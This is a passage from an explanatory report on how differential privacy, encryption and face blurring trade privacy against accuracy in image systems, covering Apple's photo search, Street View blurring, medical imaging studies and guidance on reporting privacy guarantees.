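Researchers usually plot accuracy against ε. If an error in the privacy calculation makes the reported ε too small, the measured accuracy doesn't change, but the curve understates how much accuracy is lost for a given guarantee. In De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results without pretraining, tightening ε from 8 to 4 lowered accuracy by 7.9 points. If the true ε of such a model were twice the reported one, the curve could understate the loss by about that much. The same error would matter much less after public pretraining, which makes accuracy less sensitive to ε.

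Comparisons between methods that share the same training code and batch settings should mostly remain valid, because the error affects them all similarly. A lead of a point or two over a method from another paper is less reliable if one team shuffled its images and the other sampled them independently.

Audits can't justify moving a model to a lower ε on the curves. A model with a proven ε of 8 and an audited value of 1 may be much more private than its position on the curve suggests, but the audit shows only that ε is at least 1. Replotting the model at ε = 1 would mean assuming that no stronger attack is possible.

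## What systems in use show

Most measurements of lost accuracy come from tests on existing image collections. A few companies also protect images in public products, including Apple's photo search and Google's Street View. These systems run on a far larger scale than the experiments, and their users encounter failures that may not appear in tests. But they are a poor guide to how much protection reduces accuracy, because operators seldom publish a comparison with an unprotected version. Companies also probably do not release features that protection has made too inaccurate, so the systems in use are likely to be those that lost the least accuracy.

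### Searching a photo library for landmarks

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which arrived with iOS 18 in 2024, lets people search their photos for a landmark such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the photos have no saved location. The list of landmarks is too big for a phone, according to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, so the phone has to consult a server. Apple uses HE to keep the server from seeing what is in the photo:

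1. A model on the phone looks for a region that may contain a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the region looks.
2. The phone rounds each number to 8 bits, which allows 256 values, and encrypts the list.
3. Apple divides its landmark database into groups of similar entries. The phone picks the closest group and sends the group's number with the encrypted list.
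4. The server compares the encrypted list with the landmarks in that group and returns encrypted similarity scores.
5. The phone decrypts the scores and chooses the best match, also taking into account each landmark's popularity and any location data on the phone.

The server sees the group's number, so it doesn't have to search the whole database, but the number could reveal roughly what the photo shows. To limit this, the phone sends fake queries alongside the real one, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple states a DP guarantee of ε = 0.8 and δ = one in a million for each user's photo library. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with 50% confidence in a guess could justifiably raise it to at most 69%. Apple doesn't explain how well the guarantee holds as a user adds photos over the years.

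The noise here consists of extra queries whose answers the phone throws away, so it adds computing and traffic but doesn't make the search less accurate. Accuracy can still fall because of the rounding in step 2, or because the right landmark is in a group the phone didn't pick.

Apple's description includes no accuracy or speed figures for the feature. The closest evidence is in *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), which tested the underlying search method on 3.2 million text passages instead of photos, at ε = 0.1 for each round of searches. The table compares the method with two other private search systems. Search quality is the average score across queries. A query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if it isn't in the top 100.

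| System | Data stored on the device | Data sent and received per query | Queries per second on 10,000 cores | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe | 0.61 MB | 17.4 MB | 909 | 0.11 |
| Pacmann | 614 MB | 61.6 MB | 34,482 | 0.26 |
| Wally, searching 1 group | 0.04 MB | 0.56 MB | 25,974 | 0.12 |
| Wally, searching 3 groups | 0.04 MB | 1.7 MB | 9,881 | 0.16 |
| Wally, searching 5 groups | 0.04 MB | 2.6 MB | 6,667 | 0.18 |

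Searching five groups instead of one raises quality by half but cuts the speed to about a quarter. Pacmann finds the right passage more often because it follows links between similar entries instead of searching in groups, but it takes up 614 MB of phone storage, which few people would want. An unprotected system could use the same kind of search without taking up that storage. The gap between 0.18 and 0.26 is therefore a rough minimum for what Wally loses on this task. As with encrypted neural networks, most of the loss comes from choosing a simpler method that needs little enough computation to run under encryption.

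The speeds are estimates for a large server fleet based on single-core timings, and the Tiptoe figures come from a simulation. *Scalable Private Search with Wally*, Apple's summary of the method, reports eight million queries in 117 minutes, or about 1,140 a second, presumably for a different version or setup.

The method also needs many users, because their fake queries hide one another's real ones. With 500,000 people searching in the same round and 256 groups, Asi and colleagues say each person needs fewer than two fake queries on average. The formula in their privacy theorem gives about 3.3, so Wally may be slower than the table shows or may have a weaker privacy guarantee. A small hospital network would need far more fake queries per search to get the same protection.

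9to5Mac's *Enhanced Visual Search shares your photos with Apple by default* reports that one user found the feature had labelled several photos of the London skyline as San Francisco, Montreal and Shanghai. Without a count of correct labels, these examples can't establish the error rate. The model might also have made the same mistakes without encryption.

### The objection to switching it on by default

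Apple turned on Enhanced Visual Search without asking users. *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (2025) collects the complaints that followed. The developer Jeff Johnson argued that privacy includes control over one's own data as well as secrecy, so good encryption can't replace consent. The cryptographer Matthew Green would have liked to study the design before deciding whether to use it, but he discovered the setting only after it was active, while on a holiday where he had taken about 400 photos of recognisable places.

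Another commenter worried that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the landmark index and have phones report any matches. Encryption would not prevent this, because the phone itself can read the result. Defenders of the feature replied that people already face too many permission requests, and 9to5Mac's writer was happy to leave it on. Users can switch it off in the Photos settings.

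None of these objections depends on how accurate the search is. Someone who never searches for landmarks gets no benefit in return for any privacy risk, however small.

### Counting popular scenes

Apple also uses DP to learn what people photograph at popular places, such as ice skaters in Central Park in winter. The results help the Photos app choose the main picture for a collection. According to Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, only people who have agreed to share analytics take part. The phone labels its own photos and randomly picks one pair of a place and a label, such as "Central Park" and "person". It writes the pair as a long row of 0s with a single 1, then randomly flips some of the digits.

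Apple first tried using this noise alone, but each phone had to add so much that only the most prominent patterns were visible. Phones now also split each noisy row into two shares, as in MPC, and send them to separate servers. Only the combined totals from a group of 150,000 phones become readable. This hides each person among the others, so each phone can add less noise. The potential gain is large because, by the square-root rule for local noise, noise added separately by 150,000 people causes nearly 400 times the error of noise added once.

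With this design, Apple estimated how common 4.5 million pairs were across 1.5 million locations. The privacy budget was ε = 1 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to both the blogger Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* and *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025). Ted points out that Apple doesn't specify what the guarantee covers. If it covers a single contribution, someone whose phone contributes many times has weaker protection. Apple leaves accounting for several rounds of collection to future work.

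The noise affects the counts, not the model that labels the photos, so the labels are as accurate as they would be without DP. The counts are less reliable for places that few people visit, because the noise can be larger than the count itself. Apple hasn't reported how often the app picks a worse picture as a result.

### Blurring street photographs

Google has blurred faces and licence plates in Street View for well over a decade. *Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome et al., 2009) reported that Google's automatic system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94–96% of plates in test samples. On its Swiss maps site, Google says blurring works in 99% of cases.

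In 2011 a Swiss court ordered Google to blur every face and number plate in Street View, by hand if necessary. Google had argued that doing this for all its images would be prohibitively expensive, according to Search Engine Land's *Swiss Court Demands 100% Anonymity In Google Street View Photographs*. A year later the country's supreme court relaxed the order, allowing up to 1% of images to be insufficiently anonymised (Associated Press, 2012). But Google still had to guarantee complete anonymity near schools, hospitals, women's shelters and courts, where it also had to hide skin colour and clothing.

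A 1% error rate is stricter when measured per image than per face. If every image showed five people and the software missed each face 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of images would contain an unblurred face. The error rate also depends on which faces are counted. Mapillary's *Protecting Privacy in the World of Better Maps* (2019) claims that the company's software blurs more than 99% of "identifiable" faces and plates, a figure that excludes any the company considers too small or unclear to recognise.

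Independent tests can give much lower figures. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, compared their own tool, FM-Anonymize, with four others. They used 300 images from their own recordings, with 349 faces and 610 plates, and the 3,203 images in the public PP4AV collection, with 3,597 faces and 7,787 plates. A face or plate counted as protected if the tool covered at least 80% of the box that people had drawn around it. Each cell below gives the percentage protected (recall), then the number of blurred regions that matched no labelled face or plate (false positives).

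| Tool | Faces, own recordings | Plates, own recordings | Faces, PP4AV | Plates, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deface | 96.6%; 414 | Faces only | 15.9%; 5,040 | Faces only |
| EgoBlur, default threshold (0.9) | 42.7%; 3 | 40.7%; 5 | 1.7%; 110 | 13.0%; 16 |
| EgoBlur, threshold 0.5 | 59.9%; 148 | 63.8%; 36 | 3.8%; 1,554 | 34.1%; 324 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7%; 486 | 73.0%; 50 | 82.1%; 46,097 | 87.9%; 1,028 |
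| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6%; 4 | 34.9%; 82 | 2.7%; 501 | 34.5%; 1,079 |
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1%; 149 | 93.4%; 63 | 97.8%; 6,439 | 95.5%; 7,333 |

Face scores on PP4AV are very low partly because its labels enclose the whole head. A tool that blurs only the face can therefore fail the 80% test, even though Buettner and colleagues enlarged the blurred regions to compensate. On a looser test, which checks only whether the tool found the face at all, deface found 84.8% of faces and EgoBlur found 20.8% at its default threshold. On the researchers' own recordings, EgoBlur found only 44.1% of faces even on this looser test.

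The comparison favours FM-Anonymize because Buettner and colleagues chose its settings using their own recordings but ran the other tools with default settings. EgoBlur's developers designed it for video from Meta's Project Aria glasses, not for cameras on cars. FM-Anonymize also did best on PP4AV, which wasn't used to choose its settings, so tuning doesn't explain its whole lead.

### Choosing the threshold

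A detector gives each possible face or license plate a confidence score, and the software blurs those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold hides more faces and plates but also blurs more harmless parts of the scene. When Buettner and colleagues lowered EgoBlur's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, it protected 60 more faces in their recordings and made 145 more false blurs. Lowering the threshold for plates protected 141 more and made only 31 more false blurs, so a single threshold for both would be a poor choice.

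Buettner and colleagues rank the tools by recall, because nobody can make a face private again once it is public, while a false blur usually hides only a few pixels. But UrbanAnonymizer made about 14 false face blurs per image on PP4AV, and some could cover things that a driving model needs to detect. Some of the blurs counted as false may also be tiny real faces that the people labelling the images skipped.

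A second check can remove false blurs without the need for a higher threshold. Google's early system flagged far too many regions, then discarded the implausible ones. FM-Anonymize estimates which way each head is turned and does not blur the backs of heads. It also ignores faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels. Removing that minimum size protected only one more face in the researchers' recordings but raised false blurs from 149 to 675.

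With its extra checks, FM-Anonymize needs about 3 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so an hour of video at ten frames a second would take 30 hours. Painting in synthetic heads adds another 4 seconds per image. A body-pose model's output matched the original more closely with synthetic heads (AP 79.6) than with blurring (AP 54.1), but re-identification rose from 4.0% to 6.2% for an attacker who already had the original images.

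Faces that the detector misses can undo the benefit of a good generator. Buettner and colleagues also tested their reproduction of LDFA, an older replacement method, on 225 faces. Its detector missed 38, and the attacker identified all of them. The attacker also identified 57.8% of the faces that LDFA replaced. In a more realistic test, the attacker had only a slightly later picture of each person. Face recognition then matched 18.6% of faces both before and after LDFA, so the replacement gave no measurable protection, whereas blurring reduced the rate to 2.5%.

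### Hospitals and research archives

At least one large archive, the Alzheimer's study ADNI, already defaces scans routinely. Its published test of brain shrinkage compares the same scans with and without defacing, which is unusual among systems in use. Defacing also takes analysts' time, because they check every defaced scan, but the test doesn't measure this.

There is much less evidence about DP and encryption in everyday medical imaging. The hospital experiments with private training and encrypted analysis used stored images, and none measured a system that doctors relied on for daily diagnosis. Ted's list of DP projects includes no analysis of medical scans in its main section, which covers projects with documented privacy budgets. The health data in that section includes birth records from Israel's Ministry of Health, at ε = 9.98, and Google searches for symptoms.

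Hospitals may still be using these methods. Ted calls the list almost certainly incomplete. It covers only DP, so it would omit a hospital that analyses encrypted scans, and it would also omit one that trains models with DP for internal use and publishes nothing. But without published figures from such a hospital, outsiders can't check whether the small losses in the best experiments persist when scanners, patients and software change.

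## How studies measure and report the balance

Researchers, unlike most companies, usually publish a comparison with an unprotected version, but the loss they report depends heavily on which figures they compare. For example, the same private chest X-ray model is 1.65 points worse than one baseline and 13 points worse than another. Some published privacy scores aren't based on any test of privacy.

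### Four formats and what they hide

The shortest way to report a result is to give one score before protection and one after, but this describes only one setting. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' X-ray model lost 2.4 points at ε = 7.89 and 6.6 points at ε = 0.29, and a reader couldn't infer the second loss from the first. A single pair of scores also leaves out how much the result varies between training runs, which matters most when the loss is small.

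A curve of accuracy against ε covers several privacy settings, but its horizontal axis is easy to misread. Moving from ε = 4 to ε = 8 multiplies the largest permitted ratio between two probabilities by e⁴, or about 55, so it does not simply halve the protection. Curves from different papers can also be hard to compare, because the papers may use different values of δ, use different accounting methods, or differ in whether they protect single images or whole patients.

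Blurring and face replacement usually have no ε, so researchers plot accuracy against the success rate of an attack. They often draw a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the best results. A method is on the frontier if no other tested method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on blurred images and an attacker identifies 30% of the people. With masking the figures are 85% and 10%, and with pixelation 84% and 20%. Masking beats pixelation on both measures, so pixelation is off the frontier. The choice between blurring and masking depends on how much the developer values accuracy relative to privacy.

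The frontier shows only the best of the methods tested, against the attack used. A different attack can move the points, as happened when two recognisers were run on faces that FAMS had replaced. The attack score is usually an average, so it can hide the higher risk to a few people.

The last format, a combined index, adds or multiplies several scores into one number. This makes methods easy to rank, but someone has to choose the weights. The total alone doesn't show whether a method preserves accuracy but leaks a lot of private information, or protects privacy but ruins the images.

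### Scoring privacy, utility and practicality separately

In *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025) scored privacy and utility separately. They compared 11 ways of altering people in pictures, including blurring, masking, cartoon-like avatars and synthetic people, and gave each method three scores.

For privacy, they built HR-VISPR, a set of about 10,000 images with 18 labels such as age, gender, race and type of clothing. They trained a classifier to recognise these attributes in the original images, then ran it on the altered ones. The lower its average precision, the better the privacy score. For utility, they trained an object detector on each altered version of the images and measured how well it found people and nine kinds of object, mostly vehicles. Practicality combines three measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

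$$P=w_rR+w_iI+w_tT .$$

R is robustness, meaning how reliably the method leaves no recognisable trace of the original people. I is intelligibility, meaning how closely the altered images as a whole resemble the originals. T is speed. The three weights w add up to 1. The table shows how practicality changes with the weights for three of the methods. TeD-SPAD is a neural network that alters the whole picture.

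| Method | 80% robustness | 80% intelligibility | 80% speed | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeD-SPAD | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Masking people | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Synthetic people | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Each of the three methods ranks first under at least one set of weights. The totals imply that TeD-SPAD scored about 1 for robustness and speed but only 0.13 for intelligibility, while synthetic people scored 0 for robustness and speed and 1 for intelligibility. The equal-weight totals don't show these differences. The scores also suggest that the best of the 11 methods on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If so, adding a faster method to the comparison would lower the others' practicality scores.

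Separate scores still depend on what each one measures. Replacing people with synthetic ones ranked last for privacy, with a score close to that of the unaltered images. The classifier detects whether a picture shows a face, an age or a gender, and a synthetic person has all of these even though they don't belong to a real person. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge that replacement protects identity better than its rank suggests. They also acknowledge that the score overrates a method that shrinks and then sharpens the whole image. It ranked among the most private, although people can still make out clothing, skin and hair colour.

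Completely masking people lowered the classifier's score for detecting a face by only 5.5%. Most of the pictures probably show a face, so a classifier that always predicts one will usually be right. The background also reveals some attributes. For example, a basketball arena suggests sportswear.

The comparison also tests the protection less severely than a real attacker would. The object detector was trained on altered images, but the privacy classifier was trained only on originals. An attacker who retrained on altered images, as Fan's did, might recover much more. The utility scores measure agreement with another detector, including its mistakes, because that detector, rather than people, supplied the correct answers.

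### Choosing the baseline

The same private model can appear to lose very different amounts of accuracy depending on the baseline. Mokhtari and colleagues report that a classifier built on CLIP had an AUROC of 82.28% on the CheXpert X-rays without DP and 80.63% at ε = 1. Their table also lists the best published results from other teams. The first three rows below compare the private CLIP model with different baselines, and the last row compares the best published models with and without DP.

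| Baseline without DP | AUROC | Private model at ε = 1 | AUROC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same CLIP model | 82.28% | CLIP model | 80.63% | 1.65 |
| Wide-ResNet from the same study | 87.62% | CLIP model | 80.63% | 6.99 |
| Best published model | 93.7% | CLIP model | 80.63% | 13.1 |
| Best published model | 93.7% | Best published private model | 86.3% | 7.4 |

Only the first row isolates the effect of private training, so it is the right comparison for researchers trying to improve DP-SGD. It is a poor comparison for a hospital, which has no reason to start with a model that scores 82%.

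Presenting the third row as the loss from DP would be the opposite mistake, because 11.4 of the 13.1 points were missing before anyone added noise. The best published model used a different network, and its developers trained it to maximise AUROC, while Mokhtari and colleagues used the same batch size and number of passes for all their models. The last row is closest to what a hospital would give up by choosing DP, although different teams built those two models as well.

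Ranking methods by their accuracy loss can also favour weak models, because they have less accuracy to lose. On the same X-rays, a simple classifier on top of a network pretrained on synthetic patterns lost only 0.68 points at ε = 1, while the Wide-ResNet lost 9.16. But the Wide-ResNet was still more accurate with DP, at 78.46% compared with 76.81%. Studies should therefore report the score with DP as well as the loss.

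### Leakage scores that nobody measured

*A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* reports a "leakage score" for each of four versions of the same system. The researchers divided one public dataset among five simulated hospitals and tested each version on 1,143 images.

| Protection | Leakage score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 95.88% | 99.54% |
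| Secure aggregation | 0.6 | 93.96% | 99.65% |
| DP | 0.4 | 92.91% | 99.24% |
| DP and secure aggregation | 0.2 | 93.00% | 99.52% |

The researchers chose these four scores themselves rather than measuring them with an attack. The paper's outline of the program includes a step that assigns the numbers. In the methods section, the researchers say they will simulate attacks on the model updates, but they later concede that they didn't carry out full attacks or measure their success. The order of the scores is plausible, since two protections should leak less than one. But the sizes of the gaps between the scores are meaningless, and a plot of accuracy against them isn't evidence of a trade-off.

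The paper also presents a Pareto frontier of accuracy, privacy and communication. Its program calculates leakage as 1 divided by the privacy budget. If that budget is ε, as the paper defines it elsewhere, the formula is backwards, because a larger ε allows more leakage. The program calculates accuracy by formula as well, subtracting a penalty for the share of the network that the hospitals leave untrained. This formula doesn't include the noise, so the frontier can't show how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. The sentence that should state the values of ε and δ omits them.

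The accuracy scores come from real training. With secure aggregation, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, or 22 more mistakes in 1,143 images. This drop is odd, because the hidden updates should add up to the same sum as the unhidden ones.

Secure aggregation usually rounds numbers before hiding them, and coarse rounding could damage a model. But AUROC rose slightly, which suggests that the model ranked the images as well as before. Adding secure aggregation to DP also raised accuracy by 0.09 points, or one image. If rounding consistently harmed the model, accuracy should have fallen there too.

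Variation between runs is a better explanation. The researchers trained each version only once and warn that the differences may not be statistically significant. Even with the same random starting point, a tiny rounding difference early in training can produce a noticeably better or worse model. A software error is also possible. Training each version several times would help separate chance from a consistent effect.

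The measured loss also depends on the baseline. The version with both protections is 2.9 points less accurate than unprotected federated training, but 5.9 points less accurate than a model trained on all the images in one place. About half of the larger gap therefore comes from dividing the data among the hospitals.

### What 74 medical studies report

Mohammadi and colleagues published the broadest review of DP in medical deep learning in January 2026. They searched four databases on 1 March 2025 and found 4,242 records, or 2,600 after removing duplicates. They kept 51 studies after screening and added 23 from reference lists and preprints. The 74 studies cover speech, genetic data and patient records as well as images. The search was too early to include the 2026 experiments in which pretraining on X-rays greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

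They conclude that models can keep "clinically acceptable performance" at ε of about 10, especially on images, but often lose substantial accuracy at ε of about 1. The table shows some of the image results they collected.

| Images | Score | Without DP | At a smaller ε | At a larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (dermoscopy) | Accuracy | 69% | About 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
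| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 88% | Not given | 78% (ε = 5.6) |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy | 93% | 85% (ε = 1) | 91% (ε = 10) |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 99% | 96% (ε = 2) | 98% (ε = 10) |
| Chest CT | Accuracy | 99.5% | Not given | 97.4% (ε = 8) |
| Tissue slides | Accuracy | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% (ε = 10) |

The figures support the general pattern but don't establish a typical loss for each kind of image. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points at ε = 10 in one brain MRI study and by 10 points at ε = 5.6 in another. The studies used different networks, datasets and diagnoses, any of which could have affected the loss more than ε did. On chest CT, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but the error rate rose about fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.6%.

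In the tissue-slide study, accuracy was lower at ε = 10 than at ε = 2.9, although the larger ε requires less noise. Less noise shouldn't make the same model less accurate on average. The two figures may come from different training settings, or the difference may be chance. In either case, they don't reliably show how accuracy changes with ε.

Another row in the review, on abdominal CT, compares two different measures: an AUROC of 96% without DP and a Dice score of 94% with it. The 96% appears to come from the pneumonia test in the same study by Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, not from the liver model.

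"Clinically acceptable" is the reviewers' own judgement, since the review did not cover the views of doctors and patients. They also describe ε between 5 and 10 as strong protection, although the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak. A reader who relies on the review's summary could easily believe that strong privacy protection barely reduces accuracy.

Missing details make the results harder to interpret. Many studies give ε without δ, and few test several values of ε. Of the 29 DP-SGD studies the review lists, eight have no stated accounting method, including five of the nine that used federated learning. One of the eight is the dermoscopy study, whose fall from 69% to about 43% is the largest in the table. A loose calculation could have overstated its ε, in which case the model had more protection than ε = 3 suggests. The review lists only five of the 74 studies as examining how DP affected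 different groups of patients.

Mohammadi and colleagues correctly explain that queries to a finished model use none of the privacy budget, but they later write that repeated queries use it up and recommend that hospitals limit them. That advice applies only to systems that access the private data again for each answer.

### What a study should state

Is 90% accuracy at ε = 1 better or worse than 95% at ε = 2? Mokhtari and colleagues raise this question to show why results at arbitrary privacy levels are hard to compare. Their proposed rules for image classification remove some of the freedom:

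- Report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8.
- Set δ to the largest power of ten that is no greater than one divided by the number of training images. This gives one in a million for CheXpert and one in 100,000 for the smaller EyePACS.
- Name the accounting method behind the stated ε.
- Name the pretraining data, and compare models only within the same category.
- Track the best models that use no private images at all, so that nobody presents a private model as the record holder when one with ε = 0 is more accurate.

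Mohammadi and colleagues ask for much of the same information and say every study should also report the same model's performance without DP. They want studies to report results for each patient group at several values of ε and explain the medical reason for choosing those groups.

Repeated runs also matter. Over three runs at each setting, Mokhtari and colleagues' Wide-ResNet averaged 79.40% on CheXpert at ε = 3 and 80.98% at ε = 5. The standard deviation at ε = 3 was 1.57 points, about as large as the difference, so a single run at each setting could have put the two in the opposite order.

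These benchmark rules don't require a study to count the privacy lost while developers try different settings. They also don't specify whether the guarantee should cover each image or each patient, which matters for datasets like CheXpert, which has about 3.5 images per patient.

The second omission is a central concern in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which NIST finalised in March 2025. In the December 2023 draft, NIST uses the term "unit of privacy" for what a guarantee covers and recommends protecting everything a person contributed as the default. It also warns against directly comparing guarantees with different units, even if their ε and δ are identical.

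The draft also shows how the choice of δ can make a guarantee look stronger. Some versions of DP state the guarantee with a different number, such as ρ in "zero-concentrated" DP. A standard formula converts it:

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For ρ = 0.1, a developer can truthfully report any of these pairs.

| δ | ε |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.45 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.25 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 4.39 |

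All three rows describe the same privacy, but to anyone who reads only ε, the first looks about three times as strong as the last. NIST's draft therefore recommends comparing guarantees at the same δ, usually 10⁻⁵, and publishing the original number so that others can redo the conversion. Small differences in δ matter much less. In this example, changing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ raises ε only from 2.25 to about 2.45, which fits Mokhtari and colleagues' remark that δ often has little effect.

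A large δ can be dangerous in itself, because a program that publishes the full record of one randomly chosen patient out of n can still satisfy the definition of differential privacy if δ is above 1/n.

Researchers haven't settled on a better format. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) also objects that whoever reports a guarantee can pick δ to get a smaller ε. Publishing every possible pair of ε and δ as a curve would solve this, but would be harder to interpret and compare than one number. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for a single number, μ, which is the distance in standard deviations between the centres of two bell curves of the same width. Finding out whether a person's record was in the data is at least as hard as telling which curve produced a single random number. If the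 record was equally likely to be in the data or not, an attacker can be right at most 69% of the time at μ = 1 and 84% at μ = 2. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, μ describes the privacy of DP-SGD very precisely.

Experts want more than the privacy budget reported. For *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers asked DP specialists what a privacy label should contain and arrived at nine categories, including the unit of privacy, the utility of the result and the outcome of practical privacy tests. Attack results should accompany the proven ε on such a label, not replace it, because audits give only a lower bound on ε.

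None of these rules determines how much accuracy to give up. Gary Howarth, who helped write the NIST guidelines, says there is "no simple answer" and that organisations must decide each time they apply DP.

### Why the three kinds of protection share no scale

Better reporting would make differential privacy studies comparable with one another, but not with studies of defacing or encryption, because the usual privacy figures for the three methods measure different things.

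| Figure | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ε, with δ | The most that one record can change the probability of any outcome | A correct proof and software that matches it |
| Re-identification rate | The share of people that one attacker matched | The attacker's software and the number of candidates |
| Encryption strength | The computing work needed to break the encryption | Nobody finding a faster method |

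No formula converts one of these privacy measures into another. In tests of a recent version of mri_reface, face recognition matched 8.2% of people to their defaced scans, but that rate doesn't correspond to a small ε. If a tool always turns the same scan into the same defaced scan, replacing one patient's scan with another's can change the probability of a given output from 0 to 1, and no finite ε bounds that change. Such a tool may still protect most people from a realistic attacker.

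The rate would change with a different group of people, because finding the right person among 200 candidates is much easier than among a million. An ε for a trained model doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it doesn't measure the privacy risk of a scan that the hospital shares separately.

Studies usually report encryption strength in bits. At 128 bits, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸, far more than any computer could perform. Encryption strength does not affect what the decrypted answer reveals.

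If researchers ran the same attack on every system and plotted the results together, the ranking would depend on which attack they chose. Encryption would appear to give no protection in a membership inference test on finished models, while differential privacy would appear to give none in a test of what data is exposed to a cloud server during the analysis.
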